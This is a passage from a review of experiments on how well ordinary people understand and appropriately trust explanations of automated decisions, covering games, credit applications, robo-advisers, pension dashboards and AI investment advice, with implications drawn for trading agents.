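| Describe how the agent decides | Saliency maps and reward bars together | Either one alone |
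| Predict its next move | Short causal explanations, a sentence naming the danger, a decision tree | A list of relevant variables |
| Identify its goal | Video of similar past behaviour | Saliency map, description of the next action |
| Find the cause of a failure | Picture of the scene the agent expected | Video and snapshots alone |

With the successful formats, people needed few steps to get from the explanation to the answer. People can follow a tree directly to an action, and the video showed the agent chasing ghosts or collecting dots. With a saliency map, people had to work out why an area mattered. Many trading dashboards rely on charts of feature attributions, which require the same guesswork.

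None of these experiments tested the same format on every task, so they don't show whether a tree would help people identify a goal, or whether a picture of the expected scene would help them predict the next move. A dashboard that works well for one of these tasks could be useless for another.

### From games to markets

These findings plausibly carry over to trading. Trading agents run the same loop of state, action and reward, and developers explain them with the same trees, charts and sentences. People struggled with too much information in one game and were overconfident in another, which suggests that the problems come more from the readers than from any particular setting.

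Familiarity with a game also seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Madumal and colleagues found no link between participants' experience of StarCraft and their scores, though the version used in the study differed from the standard game. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, knowledge of the game, knowledge of AI, age, gender and education together accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy.

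Mishra and colleagues also tested their dashboard on an agent that recommends HIV drugs. Its six inputs, such as the number of infected cells, would mean little to most people. Three HIV researchers without technical knowledge of reinforcement learning interpreted the explanations correctly. A currency trader might manage equally well with a trading agent's indicators. But only three people took part, and a member of the research team operated the dashboard for them.

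These results may not apply to trading, partly because an agent's goal is easier to see in a game. In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent whose goal is to eat dots visibly eats them, while two trading agents with different goals may look identical until the market becomes volatile. The rules of games and driving are also easier to grasp. Most people know why a car shouldn't hit the one in front, but the rescaled indicators in Portelli's tree confused even some people with a link to finance.

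If a trading agent always takes the same action in the same situation, people's predictions of its next trade can be marked right or wrong, whatever the price does afterwards. Market noise is a bigger problem when people learn from the results of trades. In the grid world, stepping on a dangerous square always ended the round with a penalty, but a sound purchase can easily lose money. A replay of past trades, the closest equivalent to the video that worked best in Ms. Pac-Man, would therefore mix good decisions that lost money with bad ones that made money.

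The explanations in the driving study were also exact, while Portelli's trees only approximated the trading agents. The causal explanations in StarCraft II depended on a map of causes that the researchers drew by hand, and they used training only to estimate the strength of each link. They could do this for a game with nine variables and known rules, but economists would struggle to agree on such a map for thirty share prices.

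Some agents may have no general rule to explain. Druce and colleagues trained one to play Amidar, a maze game, about as well as a human. Its score collapsed when they removed the enemies or marked parts of the maze as already visited, because it had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met. A trading agent could memorise its training years in the same way, and explanations of its trades might look sensible until market conditions differed from those years.

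On balance, the failures in these experiments are a better guide to trading than the successes. People who can't infer an agent's goal from a saliency map of a familiar maze are unlikely to infer it from a bar chart of unfamiliar indicators. The successes depended on accurate explanations and on environments that people could understand at a glance. A trading version of the coffee experiment would show the prices the agent was prepared for next to the prices that followed. Although most people can spot a missing ingredient, few could tell from two sets of price charts that the relationships between thirty shares had changed.

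## Experiments on dashboards that explain automated decisions

Lenders, insurers and pension funds also use computers to make decisions or give advice that ordinary customers have to understand. Researchers have tested explanations of this output on people who are much more like retail savers than StarCraft II players are. The programs are simpler than a trading agent, and most of their decisions, like the loan refusal discussed earlier, should be easier to explain than a trade.

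### Five credit card applications

The largest of these experiments comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. For *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults through an online panel and had each judge five invented credit card applications. Participants read an applicant's profile, imagined that it was their own, and then read a message from the lender giving its decision and explaining how an algorithm had helped to reach it. They could accept the decision, challenge it or answer "I don't know". The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for correct answers.

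The algorithm was a small decision tree that the researchers had built from real credit records to predict missed payments. It had six facts about each applicant, including debt collection accounts, late payments and income, but used only one to four of them in any one decision. Each participant saw one of four explanations, chosen at random:

- a data list, with all six facts, their sources and the averages for past applicants, but no indication of which facts the algorithm had used
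- an importance table, with only the facts it had used, how important each was, and whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval
- a combined table, which added the averages and sources to the importance table
- the combined table plus the exact rule, for example that the algorithm rejects anyone with a debt collection account.

No group went without an explanation, so the experiment can only compare the explanations with one another.

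Two of the five decisions were correct, and the other three wrongly rejected the applicant. In one of the three, the lender's data included a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In the other two, the data were right but the logic was flawed. The algorithm rejected an applicant who earned £180,000 because of a single debt collection account, and another who earned £280,000 without considering their income. The table shows the percentage of people who judged each decision correctly, calculated from the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) before any adjustment for age and sex.

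| Decision | Data list | Importance table | Combined table | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96.3 | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.6 |
| Correct rejection | 93.6 | 95.0 | 93.7 | 93.5 |
| Rejection based on wrong data | 92.5 | 95.4 | 95.3 | 93.0 |
| Rejection based on one fact | 76.8 | 71.5 | 70.9 | 58.9 |
| Rejection that ignored income | 51.3 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 31.5 |
| All five | 82.1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 74.7 |

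People with the data list were the least likely to challenge the decision based on wrong data, and the most likely to challenge both decisions based on flawed logic. The exact rule had the largest effect. Of the people who had it, 59% challenged the rejection based on one debt collection account, compared with 77% of those who had only the data list.

The overall scores are less impressive than they look. Someone who accepted the approval and challenged all four rejections without reading any explanations would have scored 80%, which is above the average for people who saw the rule. Few people can have used this strategy, since about 94% accepted the correct rejection, of an applicant with four debt collection accounts.

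The wrong data were also the only error that participants could check. In the other two cases, an answer counted as correct if it matched the researchers' prediction about an invented borrower. The applicant who earned £280,000 had a late payment and was using 80% of a small credit limit, so accepting that rejection was defensible. The comparison between groups is still fair because everyone judged the same five applicants.

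### Testing the regulator's two hypotheses

The FCA had not expected the effects to depend on the type of error, so Belton and colleagues formed their two hypotheses after seeing the results. The first is that simple errors are easier to spot when there is less to read. The data list had six rows, while the other explanations had only one row in the case with wrong data.

The reasons people gave for challenging a decision, which they picked from a list, support this hypothesis better than the number of challenges does. In the case with wrong data, 69% of challengers who had the data list said that the lender had entered their information incorrectly, compared with 78% to 80% in the other groups. About 64% of all people with the data list both challenged the decision and found the error, compared with about 76% of those with the importance table. Many of the challengers who gave other reasons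 may have thought the rejection was harsh.

The number of facts to check seems to matter more than the amount of detail about each one. The combined table had two more columns than the importance table, and the rule added a sentence, but challengers in these groups found the wrong entry about equally often. Belton and colleagues caution that the advantage could disappear if an algorithm used more facts, which is a concern here because a trading agent may use hundreds.

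Their second hypothesis is that people who see the algorithm's logic check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether it makes sense. Adding the rule provides the best evidence, because the combined table was otherwise the same. It reduced challenges from 71% to 59% in one case of flawed logic and from 37% to 31% in the other.

The share of people who failed to challenge the decision based on wrong data rose from 4.7% to 7.0% when they were shown the exact rule. Under the rule, a debt collection account led to rejection, and their profile showed that they had none. If people had been checking whether the lender followed the rule, they should have become better at finding this error. Perhaps an exact rule looks official, and people defer to it without checking.

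The data list's advantage over the importance table is weaker evidence for the second hypothesis, because the two also differed in whether they showed the applicant's income. The data list showed the £180,000 income next to the average of £43,166. The importance table left income out, so people had to remember it from the profile. The data list may have worked better just because it kept the best argument against the decision in view. A table that listed all six facts and marked the ones the algorithm had ignored would help separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

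People also seem to be bad at noticing what a table leaves out. The importance table listed everything the algorithm had considered about the applicant earning £280,000, and income was not on it. Yet only about 16% of the people who saw it both challenged the decision and said the algorithm had overlooked something important. About 31% did so with the data list, which didn't show what the algorithm had used. Similarly, a saver whose trading dashboard lists the top reasons for a purchase may check those reasons and never think of what is missing, such as needing the money next month.

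The three groups without the data list saw the same message about the wrong data as about the £180,000 earner. It correctly gave one debt collection account as the reason for the rejection. People in these groups could tell the two cases apart only by looking at the profile. A saver has no comparable profile of the market to check a trading agent's explanation against.

### What people learned about the algorithm

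Participants also answered three comprehension questions about the correct rejection. One asked which change to the profile would most likely get the application approved. The answer was fewer debt collection accounts, which 67% of people with the data list chose, compared with 83% to 85% in the other groups. Belton and colleagues expected this difference because the data list did not show which facts were important.

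Participants also had to say how the lender made the decision. The correct answer was that the algorithm compared the applicant with similar people and flagged risky cases for staff to review. Only 46% of people with the data list and 34% of those with the rule knew this. Every message stated that the tool did not make decisions by itself, but the rule ended with an instruction to reject the application. Anyone who took that instruction literally would have concluded that the process was automatic.

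The third result is hard to interpret. Belton and colleagues report that 86% of the data-list group correctly answered a question about debt collection accounts, but the question printed in the annex is about annual income.

The importance table made people better at identifying what most influenced the algorithm's decisions, but worse at noticing when its logic was flawed. Researchers who tested only the first ability would have considered the table the better explanation. A trading dashboard could likewise help users understand why the agent made a trade but leave them less able to notice when the agent fails.

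All the errors in this experiment also disadvantaged the applicant, so the applicant had an obvious motive to object. A saver who receives an attractive but unsound recommendation has less reason to look for mistakes.

### Robo-advice on life insurance

A robo-adviser is an online service that recommends investments based on a questionnaire. In Europe, a service that recommends a life-insurance plan must explain how the plan fits the client's characteristics, so that the client can make an informed decision. In *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023) tested in France whether such explanations help, using a simplified robo-adviser they built called Robex. Explaining Robex's advice improved neither people's understanding nor their ability to rely on the advice appropriately, compared with giving no explanation.

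*Quel degré de contrôle* (Bertrand, 2023), a presentation of the study, describes how the researchers paid 256 people to take part and divided them into eight groups of 32. Half the participants received a suitable recommendation and half an unsuitable one. Within each half, one group got no explanation, and the other three each got an explanation in a different form, either a fixed chart, a chart they could change, or a conversation. The explanations linked the person's answers, such as their investment goal and their existing savings in risky products, to the recommended plan.

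To measure how well people understood the recommendation, Bertrand asked them to estimate its risk on a scale from 1 to 5 and the share of the money that would go into a "euro fund", a common component of French life insurance. Bertrand also asked what was special about such a fund. These questions concern the plan itself, and even the groups without an explanation saw descriptions and definitions, so an explanation of how someone's age or goals influenced the advice could hardly have helped much. Another question, about which of the person's characteristics had most influenced the recommendation, was closer to what the explanations covered.

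The groups were also small. If about half of the people answer a question correctly, a difference between two groups of 32 has to be roughly 25 percentage points to be statistically significant. Combining the people who received good and bad advice gives 64 per format, but a difference of up to about 17 points could still be chance. The experiment therefore makes a large improvement unlikely, but it could easily have missed a gain as big as the one on the FCA's question about the most important fact.

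People who received an unsuitable recommendation understood it less well than those who received a suitable one. Perhaps some of them described the recommendation they expected instead of the one they received. A cautious saver who assumes the adviser has recommended a cautious plan will rate its risk as low without looking closely, and will be right only if the recommendation is suitable.

Before the experiment, Bertrand and colleagues also asked non-expert users and consumer-protection regulators what they wanted from explanations. The users were concerned about clarity and their own lack of financial knowledge and interest. The regulators were more concerned about risk, and thought existing tools were already too complex even for the intermediaries who sell these plans. Neither group was mainly concerned with which of the client's answers mattered most.

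### Mistaking the program's reasons for facts about the world

An explanation can change what people believe about a task as well as about the program. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) gave people an AI system's predictions and LIME explanations of how it had weighed each piece of information. People who saw the explanations began to weigh the information similarly.

Bauer and colleagues used an investment game. The investor can keep 10 units of money or hand them to a borrower. The investor has 20 units if the borrower repays and nothing otherwise. On average, investing therefore earns more than keeping the money only when the chance of repayment is above 50%. The investor must judge which facts about a borrower predict repayment, and the explanation shows which facts the AI system relies on.

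If the system has learned something true, copying it is sensible and people can learn from doing so. But an attribution isn't evidence about the market. A saver who keeps seeing charts that credit purchases to momentum may start to believe that momentum predicts profits, and act on that belief in an account the agent doesn't manage.

Bauer and colleagues distinguish between how people use the information in front of them and the lasting beliefs they form. In the 2021 experiment, these beliefs changed unevenly, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already thinks. Two savers could study the same dashboard for a year and come away with different ideas about what drives the market, each convinced that the agent's decisions supported their own. Researchers testing whether people understand the agent would have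 to ask them what it does separately from what they think is wise. Otherwise, a saver whose view of momentum matches the agent's strategy would get credit for understanding the agent.

### Facts about lending

Some researchers have tried explaining the subject of the decision as well as the program. In *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022), Dikmen and Burns had non-experts invest in a simulation of peer-to-peer lending, in which people lend directly to each other. An AI assistant advised all the participants, and some also had access to knowledge about lending gathered from expert decision-makers. Those participants trusted the assistant less and relied on it less when it was wrong, but their overall investing results were no better.

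*A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Dikmen's doctoral thesis, describes a very similar experiment with 60 people. Some saw the expert knowledge on a separate display, some received it through the assistant, and some did not get it. Here too, people with the knowledge relied less on wrong advice, but the thesis reports that they also performed the task better. The two accounts may describe different experiments or use different measures of success. With so few people, an effect on investing results could easily appear in one analysis and not in another.

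Both accounts report that knowledge of lending helped people notice when the assistant was wrong, a result that is more useful for trading dashboards. In the FCA experiment, by contrast, details of the algorithm's logic made flawed decisions harder to notice. Someone who knows why a lender cares about a borrower's existing debts can form their own opinion and compare it with the advice. A similar note for a trading agent might explain why buying after price falls tends to lose money in a long decline. But neither Dikmen and Burns nor the thesis reports testing whether people could predict the assistant's advice, so the knowledge may have helped people evaluate individual recommendations without improving their understanding of the assistant.

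### Pension dashboards

Online experiments last minutes, and participants are paid to read the screen. *Do online pension dashboards affect pension knowledge and expectations?* (Kramer, Lensink and Plantinga, 2024) studied people who could decide for themselves whether to look at a dashboard. It covered the 14,521 active members aged 45 to 66 of two pension funds in the Netherlands. The dashboard showed members their pension rights and let them try out choices such as retiring early. The study tests only whether a financial dashboard can teach people anything, because this one did not explain an automated decision.

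The researchers invited a random 60% of the members to visit the dashboard and sent the others general information about pensions. Only 10% of those invited visited it within two months, compared with 3.9% of the rest. Six weeks after the invitations, the researchers asked all the members to fill in a survey, and 2,399 did.

On average, people answered 51% of the knowledge questions correctly, and an invitation raised this by 4.2 percentage points. Most of the people invited never opened the dashboard, so the effect on those who did must have been larger. Kramer and colleagues estimate it with a method that amounts to

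$$\text{effect of a visit} = \frac{\text{effect of an invitation}}{\text{extra share of people who visited}} \approx \frac{4.2}{0.12} = 35 \text{ percentage points}$$

Their results imply an increase in visits of 0.12 for the people surveyed, who were more likely than other members to visit. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 13 to 58 points. It also assumes that the invitation helped only by getting people to use the dashboard, but some people may have learned from documents explaining the pension rules, which were on the same websites.

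Scores on individual questions suggest that the dashboard did teach people something. They rose most clearly on questions about options that people could try out on the screen, such as retiring early, working part-time before full retirement, and taking a higher pension at first and a lower one later. The share of correct answers about early retirement, for example, rose from 57% to 65%. Scores on more general questions, such as those about pension institutions, hardly changed.

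Yet people who received an invitation were no better at saying how much pension they would get. The researchers asked for a minimum and a maximum and checked whether the amount in the fund's records fell between them. About 65% of people got this wrong, whether or not they had been invited. People who had recently gone through an event such as a divorce or losing a job had the most reason to consult a dashboard, but the invitation raised their average error rate across three questions about their own pension by about nine percentage points. Kramer and colleagues suggest that these events may have confused them.

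A saver could similarly learn from a trading dashboard what a stop-loss order is (an instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level) and still not know how much the agent might lose. A test of general knowledge would not reveal this gap. Any gain in knowledge might also fade. Kramer and colleagues surveyed people 6 to 11 weeks after the invitations and cite a Norwegian study in which the benefit of a pension brochure had disappeared after four months.

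Other pension experiments show that information can affect understanding and behaviour separately. *Supporting decision-making in retirement planning* (2018) describes a controlled experiment in which people read pension statements with or without explanatory diagrams. The diagrams made little or no difference to what people remembered or understood, but one that related contributions to future income led more people to recommend higher contributions. That may have been good advice, but a similar diagram could presumably also encourage people to put money into a trading agent they do not understand.

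The FCA's *Reading between the lines* (2025) reports more favourable results. It tested messages that contained a ready-made suggestion about either increasing pension contributions or taking money out of a pension. The FCA found that adding information about the suggestion and how it was generated improved people's overall understanding in both cases. Understanding a suggestion is easier than noticing that it is unsound, so this finding is compatible with the credit experiment, where some explanations also improved people's answers about the algorithm.

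### What people said they liked

In the FCA's credit experiment, people's opinions of the explanations did not match their performance. The table repeats the overall accuracy scores next to the percentage of people who gave each favourable answer.

| | Data list | Importance table | Combined table | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions judged correctly | 82.1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 74.7 |
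| Had enough information | 62.4 | 74.1 | 75.8 | 78.5 |
| Information was helpful | 92.3 | 94.7 | 93.3 | 93.5 |
| Confident about disagreeing | 72.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 76.5 |

Groups that more often said they had enough information judged the decisions less accurately. A lender that chose its explanation by asking customers whether they had been told enough would have picked the one that led to the most mistakes. More than 90% of every group said yes to the question about helpfulness, so it was almost useless for choosing among the four explanations.

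The confidence question asked how confident people would feel about disagreeing with a decision if they thought it was wrong. Belton and colleagues describe the result as people being more confident in their ability to judge the algorithm's decisions, but someone could truthfully say they would feel very confident about disagreeing and still fail to notice a wrong decision. The answers are therefore better evidence of people's willingness to object than of overconfidence in their judgement.

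In the other experiments, too, people's feelings did not match their comprehension. Robex's conversational explanations increased trust, sometimes to the users' detriment, without improving understanding. In the Dutch study, inviting people to use the dashboard raised their confidence in their knowledge of pensions by 0.06 points on a five-point scale, a marginally significant increase. Kramer and colleagues worry that greater confidence could become overconfidence, since people's forecasts of their own pensions had not improved. Dikmen's thesis also includes an online study of 100 people's views of AI in credit approval. Adding expert knowledge to the explanations improved some of those views, but this result concerns preference rather than comprehension.

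Jonaityte (2026) reviews what happens when robo-advisers add features meant to increase transparency, such as reasons for a recommended portfolio or risk score. The review finds that the evidence is less straightforward than the common assumption that explanations increase trust and that trust leads to better decisions. Transparency can educate people and make a service look competent, but it can also overwhelm people, put them off by drawing attention to uncertainty, or create a false sense of safety. The review covers two kinds of outcome, trust and reliance, and neither can show whether an investor who became more trusting had understood the advice.

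*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) describes a game in which people ran a lemonade stand with real money at stake and could use an algorithm's advice. The researchers measured how often people adopted the algorithm, how much they trusted it and what they would pay for it. Telling people how accurate it was led more of them to adopt it at first. The researchers conclude that users often need only very general facts to accept such a system, which suggests that accepting a system is a poor sign of understanding it.

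After the algorithm failed, people given more detailed explanations lost less trust in it, and more of them kept using it. The researchers present this as a benefit, which it is if the failure was bad luck. But if a trading agent lost money because its policy no longer suits the market, a detailed explanation could persuade a saver to keep using it and lose more.

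## Experiments on trusting an agent too much

Over-trust is one of four possible outcomes when a trading agent makes a recommendation.

| | User follows it | User rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendation | Justified reliance | Under-trust |
| Unsound recommendation | Over-trust | Justified rejection |

A recommendation is sound if it was worth following on the information available at the time, whether or not the trade made money. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, 60 sound and 40 unsound. As in the earlier example, a sound purchase gains $1 on average and an unsound one loses 75 cents. Two savers each follow 60 of the 100.

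| | Sound ones followed | Unsound ones followed | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective saver | 54 of 60 | 6 of 40 | $49.50 |
| Indiscriminate saver | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | $18.00 |

Both savers confirm 60% of the trades, and both might rate their trust at 3 out of 5. Neither figure shows that the indiscriminate saver follows four times as much bad advice as the other.

A change in average trust is just as hard to interpret. If a new dashboard led the indiscriminate saver to follow 80% of all recommendations instead of 60%, their trust rating would go up and they would gain another $6. With a worse agent, whose recommendations were 40 sound and 60 unsound, the same change would also raise the rating but would cost them $1.

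### Apartment prices and a model with a known flaw

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 crowdworkers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted facts about each one. Some people had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Within each group, half could see the weights (a "clear" model) and half saw only the predicted price (a "black box"). The models' rounded predictions were the same for all but one apartment.

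In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the real price after each, then took a test with twelve more. People with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Another group had no model. The last two apartments were chosen to make the models err. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so they greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

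People with the clear two-input model were the best at forward prediction. On ordinary apartments, they did not follow the model more closely than other people did, although they would have been more accurate if they had. On the three-bathroom apartment, people with clear models stayed closer to the inflated price than people with black boxes did. That apartment was invented and had no true price. The other trap was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model estimated its price most accurately, followed by people with a black box and then people with a clear model. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results.

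People's stated confidence in a model was a poor predictor of how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, people were slightly more confident in the clear two-input model than in the black box with eight inputs, but they followed both equally closely. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who were busy reading the weights failed to notice that the apartment was odd. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they had heard of the model, and revised their estimates afterwards. This made it possible to calculate the weight of advice:

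$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.3 million and moves to $1 million has a weight of 0.25. Someone who starts at $1.2 million and stays there ends up closer to the prediction but has a weight of zero, because they did not rely on it. A log of confirmed trades doesn't show which savers relied on the agent, since some would have made the same trade anyway.

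The weight of advice hardly differed between the clear two-input model and the black box with eight inputs. But people with clear models corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Giving their own estimate first may have helped them notice the odd apartments. Participants also had less practice in this experiment and saw the odd apartments mixed in with the others, so the early estimates may not be the only reason for the improvement.

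The fourth experiment is more convincing because it repeated the original procedure and only added a note, for some people, pointing out the unusual apartments. People with clear models again corrected the mistake less when they didn't see the note, but the note almost eliminated the difference. A trading dashboard could show a similar warning when the market looks unlike the agent's training data. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments were unusual, while a developer would need software that recognises an unusual market before the agent loses money.

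### Explanations that help people reject bad advice

In the experiments described earlier, some explanations helped people reject bad advice, while others made them accept more of it. The helpful ones gave people something to compare with the recommendation, such as a fact about lending, reasons for the opposite forecast or a description of the conditions in which a StarCraft agent fails. The harmful ones, such as the lender's exact rule and the conversational explanations of life-insurance advice, mostly gave more detail about how the program had reached its answer or presented that answer more persuasively.

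The apartment experiments fit this pattern, since a person's own first estimate and a note about an odd apartment both give the person something to compare against. The pattern is still a hypothesis, because it comes from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways.

*Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets people make such comparisons themselves. It explains a learning agent's action in a sentence, and users can edit what the agent observed to see whether its behaviour changes. Seven developers and seven end users tried it, and the end users reported that it helped them tell when the agents worked well and when they didn't. Teams of people and agents performed 25.1% better with the system than with a baseline explanation in a driving task, and 16.9% better in StarCraft II. These percentages are very uncertain because so few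 people took part. A saver could use the same editing feature to see what a trading agent would do in a market crash.

### Whether people overrule the right recommendations

A confirm button protects savers only if they reject the bad trades. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested a similar arrangement outside finance with 292 people, more than half of them students at a technical university in Zurich. Participants predicted how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test from nine facts about each pupil. They could choose to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. One group could not change the estimate they received, while the other saw it already filled in and could change it before submitting.

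People chose the model 66% of the time when its estimate was final and about 73% of the time when they could change it. Being able to change the estimate also made them more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100 instead of 41), but those predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4.

People changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not simply accepting whatever they saw. But when an estimate was off by at least 26 percentiles, they were less likely to change it (60% of the time, compared with 64% for better estimates), and their changes were smaller.

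Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake". That may be a little harsh, because the participants had only the facts that the model had. If a pupil did far better than those facts suggested, nobody could have predicted it from them. The participants also never learned the true scores, so they could not find out that their changes were making things worse. A saver deciding whether to press a confirm button is usually in a worse position, because they have less information than the agent. They can still improve the decision if they know something the agent doesn't, such as a plan to buy a house in the spring.

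Professionals may do better. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study conducted with a large European savings bank, found that bankers with the final say over AI advice did not overrule it inefficiently.

Incorrect advice can also influence people before they have formed their own view. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. A supposed AI system gave support either before or after people made their own judgement, and incorrect support affected their judgements.

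### Sound and unsound investment advice

For *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), the Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian financial regulator, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation, recruited 7,771 Canadians to divide an imaginary $20,000 among shares, fixed income (such as bonds) and cash. A short questionnaire sorted people into three types of investor. Most then received a suggestion that either suited their type (sound) or clearly didn't (unsound). The suggestion came from a human adviser, an AI tool or a human using an AI tool. The table gives the suggested percentages in shares, fixed income and cash. Its unsound suggestions are from the second of two rounds.

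| Type of investor | Sound suggestion | Unsound suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 80 / 15 / 5 | 15 / 80 / 5 |
| Balanced | 60 / 35 / 5 | 20 / 75 / 5 |
| Conservative | 20 / 75 / 5 | 75 / 20 / 5 |

In a later presentation, the Ontario Securities Commission reported that people followed sound advice more than unsound advice. But choosing something close to the sound suggestion may not show that people followed it, since someone with good judgement would do so without any advice. In the first round, the unsound suggestions put 20% in cash, roughly what people wanted anyway, so people seemed to follow the unsound advice more closely. For the second round, the researchers reduced the cash to 5% and added a group that received no suggestion. They compared the new unsound groups with the sound groups from three months earlier, so people were not randomly assigned to sound or unsound advice.

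The source of the advice made little difference. Compared with suggestions from the human alone, people's choices were 3.5% closer to suggestions from the AI tool and 8.9% closer to those from the human using an AI tool. Neither difference met the researchers' threshold for significance. The commission takes this as a sign that Canadians trust AI suggestions, but people who trusted neither source very much could also have followed both equally closely. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) likewise found no preference between a human adviser and a robo-adviser called FinBot, except that people considered the human slightly more dependable.

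*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how much AI advice can change a person's choices. The researchers asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each person then saw one of two recommendations, chosen at random, and could revise their allocation. Two language models had written the recommendations from the same product information. One recommendation put a lot of money in a few risky products, and the other was more cautious and spread the money more widely.

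Choi and colleagues placed each person's final portfolio on a scale from 0 (the cautious recommendation) to 1 (the aggressive one). People randomly assigned the aggressive recommendation ended up about 0.37 higher on average than those assigned the cautious one, although neither recommendation took account of the person's age, savings or attitude to risk. The advice changed how much risk people took but made no detectable difference to their Sharpe ratios.

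Half of the participants also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. It had no detectable effect on how far people followed the advice, so people do not seem to need an explanation to change their retirement plans on a machine's advice. A longer or more personal explanation might have had an effect, and an experiment of this size could miss a small one.

People could also reject the advice for bad reasons. Some wrongly believed that their first portfolio was better in every respect than the recommended one. These people revised their portfolios as much as others did, but moved less towards the recommendation. Choi and colleagues asked about these beliefs afterwards, so some people may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

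The way advice is presented can change how much people rely on it, even when its quality stays the same. *Human-Robo-advisor collaboration in decision-making* (Mahmud, Islam and Krishnan, 2025) reports an experiment in which 334 people tended to rely on robo-advisers. Their reliance varied with the information they had about the adviser's performance and with whether the advice was framed in terms of gains or losses. Considering performance is sensible if the figures are informative, but a saver who accepts "a 60% chance of a gain" and rejects "a 40% chance of a loss" is responding to the wording of the same forecast.

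### How long a track record has to be

Savers could correct too much or too little trust by watching the agent's results, but in markets that takes years. Suppose an agent's trades win 52% of the time, with wins and losses of equal size, and a saver wants to distinguish it from one that wins 50% of the time by luck. The saver accepts a 5% risk of seeing skill where there is none and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real thing. The number of trades needed is

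$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.50 \times 0.50} + 0.84\sqrt{0.52 \times 0.48}}{0.52 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}900$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. At one trade per trading day, that is more than 19 years. After 1,000 trades, or about four years, an agent without any skill still has roughly a one in ten chance of having won at least 52% of the time.

An agent that makes 20 trades a day would reach 4,900 in about a year, but the calculation assumes that each trade is a separate test. If bad news makes thirty shares fall together, thirty losing trades provide little more evidence about the agent than one does.

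Judging the agent by its yearly returns is no quicker. In the earlier calculation, an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.8 needed a little over six years to reach the usual threshold of two standard errors. With a ratio of 0.5, it needs 16 years. Even then, the saver has only about an even chance of detecting the skill, because luck could put the measured result above or below the threshold. An 80% chance takes about 31 years. By then the developers would surely have retrained or replaced the agent, and the saver would have to start again.

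Savers who can't wait that long are likely to look at recent profits, which can lead them to the riskiest agents. Imagine 100 agents with no skill, each with an expected return of zero. Half have yearly returns with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other half 30%. If returns follow a bell curve, about eight agents will gain more than 30% in a year, almost certainly all from the riskier half. A ranking by profit would put these agents at the top.

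People copy investors who have succeeded by taking a lot of risk. In *Copy Trading*, Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2020) ran an experimental market resembling websites where investors can copy one another's trades. People took more risk when they saw how successful others had been, and still more when they could copy them directly. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, add that many of the copied investors had succeeded by taking a lot of risk. They suspect that savers could make the same mistake if they chose among robo-advisers by past earnings. Explaining each trade would not prevent this mistake, but stating plainly how much risk the agent had taken might.

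### What distrust costs

Trusting an agent too little can also cost people money. Lambrecht and colleagues had 742 people in the UK manage an imaginary £50 for ten weeks, and paid 100 randomly chosen participants the final value of their portfolios. One group invested alone, and another received weekly advice from an algorithm, tailored to the attitude to risk each person had shown in a lottery task. For a third group, the algorithm carried out its own advice unless the person overruled it.

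The researchers measured mistakes using each portfolio's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum that a person with a given attitude to risk would value as highly as the portfolio. The loss in the table is the certainty equivalent of the best possible choices minus that of the participant's choices.

| | No advice | Advice only | Carried out by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss from mistakes | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |
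| Portfolios adjusted in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Share of money in an inferior asset | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| People holding only the cash-like asset at the end | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |

The market was unusually harsh. Its cash-like asset lost 10% a week, so someone who held only that asset would have finished with £17.43. The amounts therefore don't apply to real savings, but the order of the three groups is informative.

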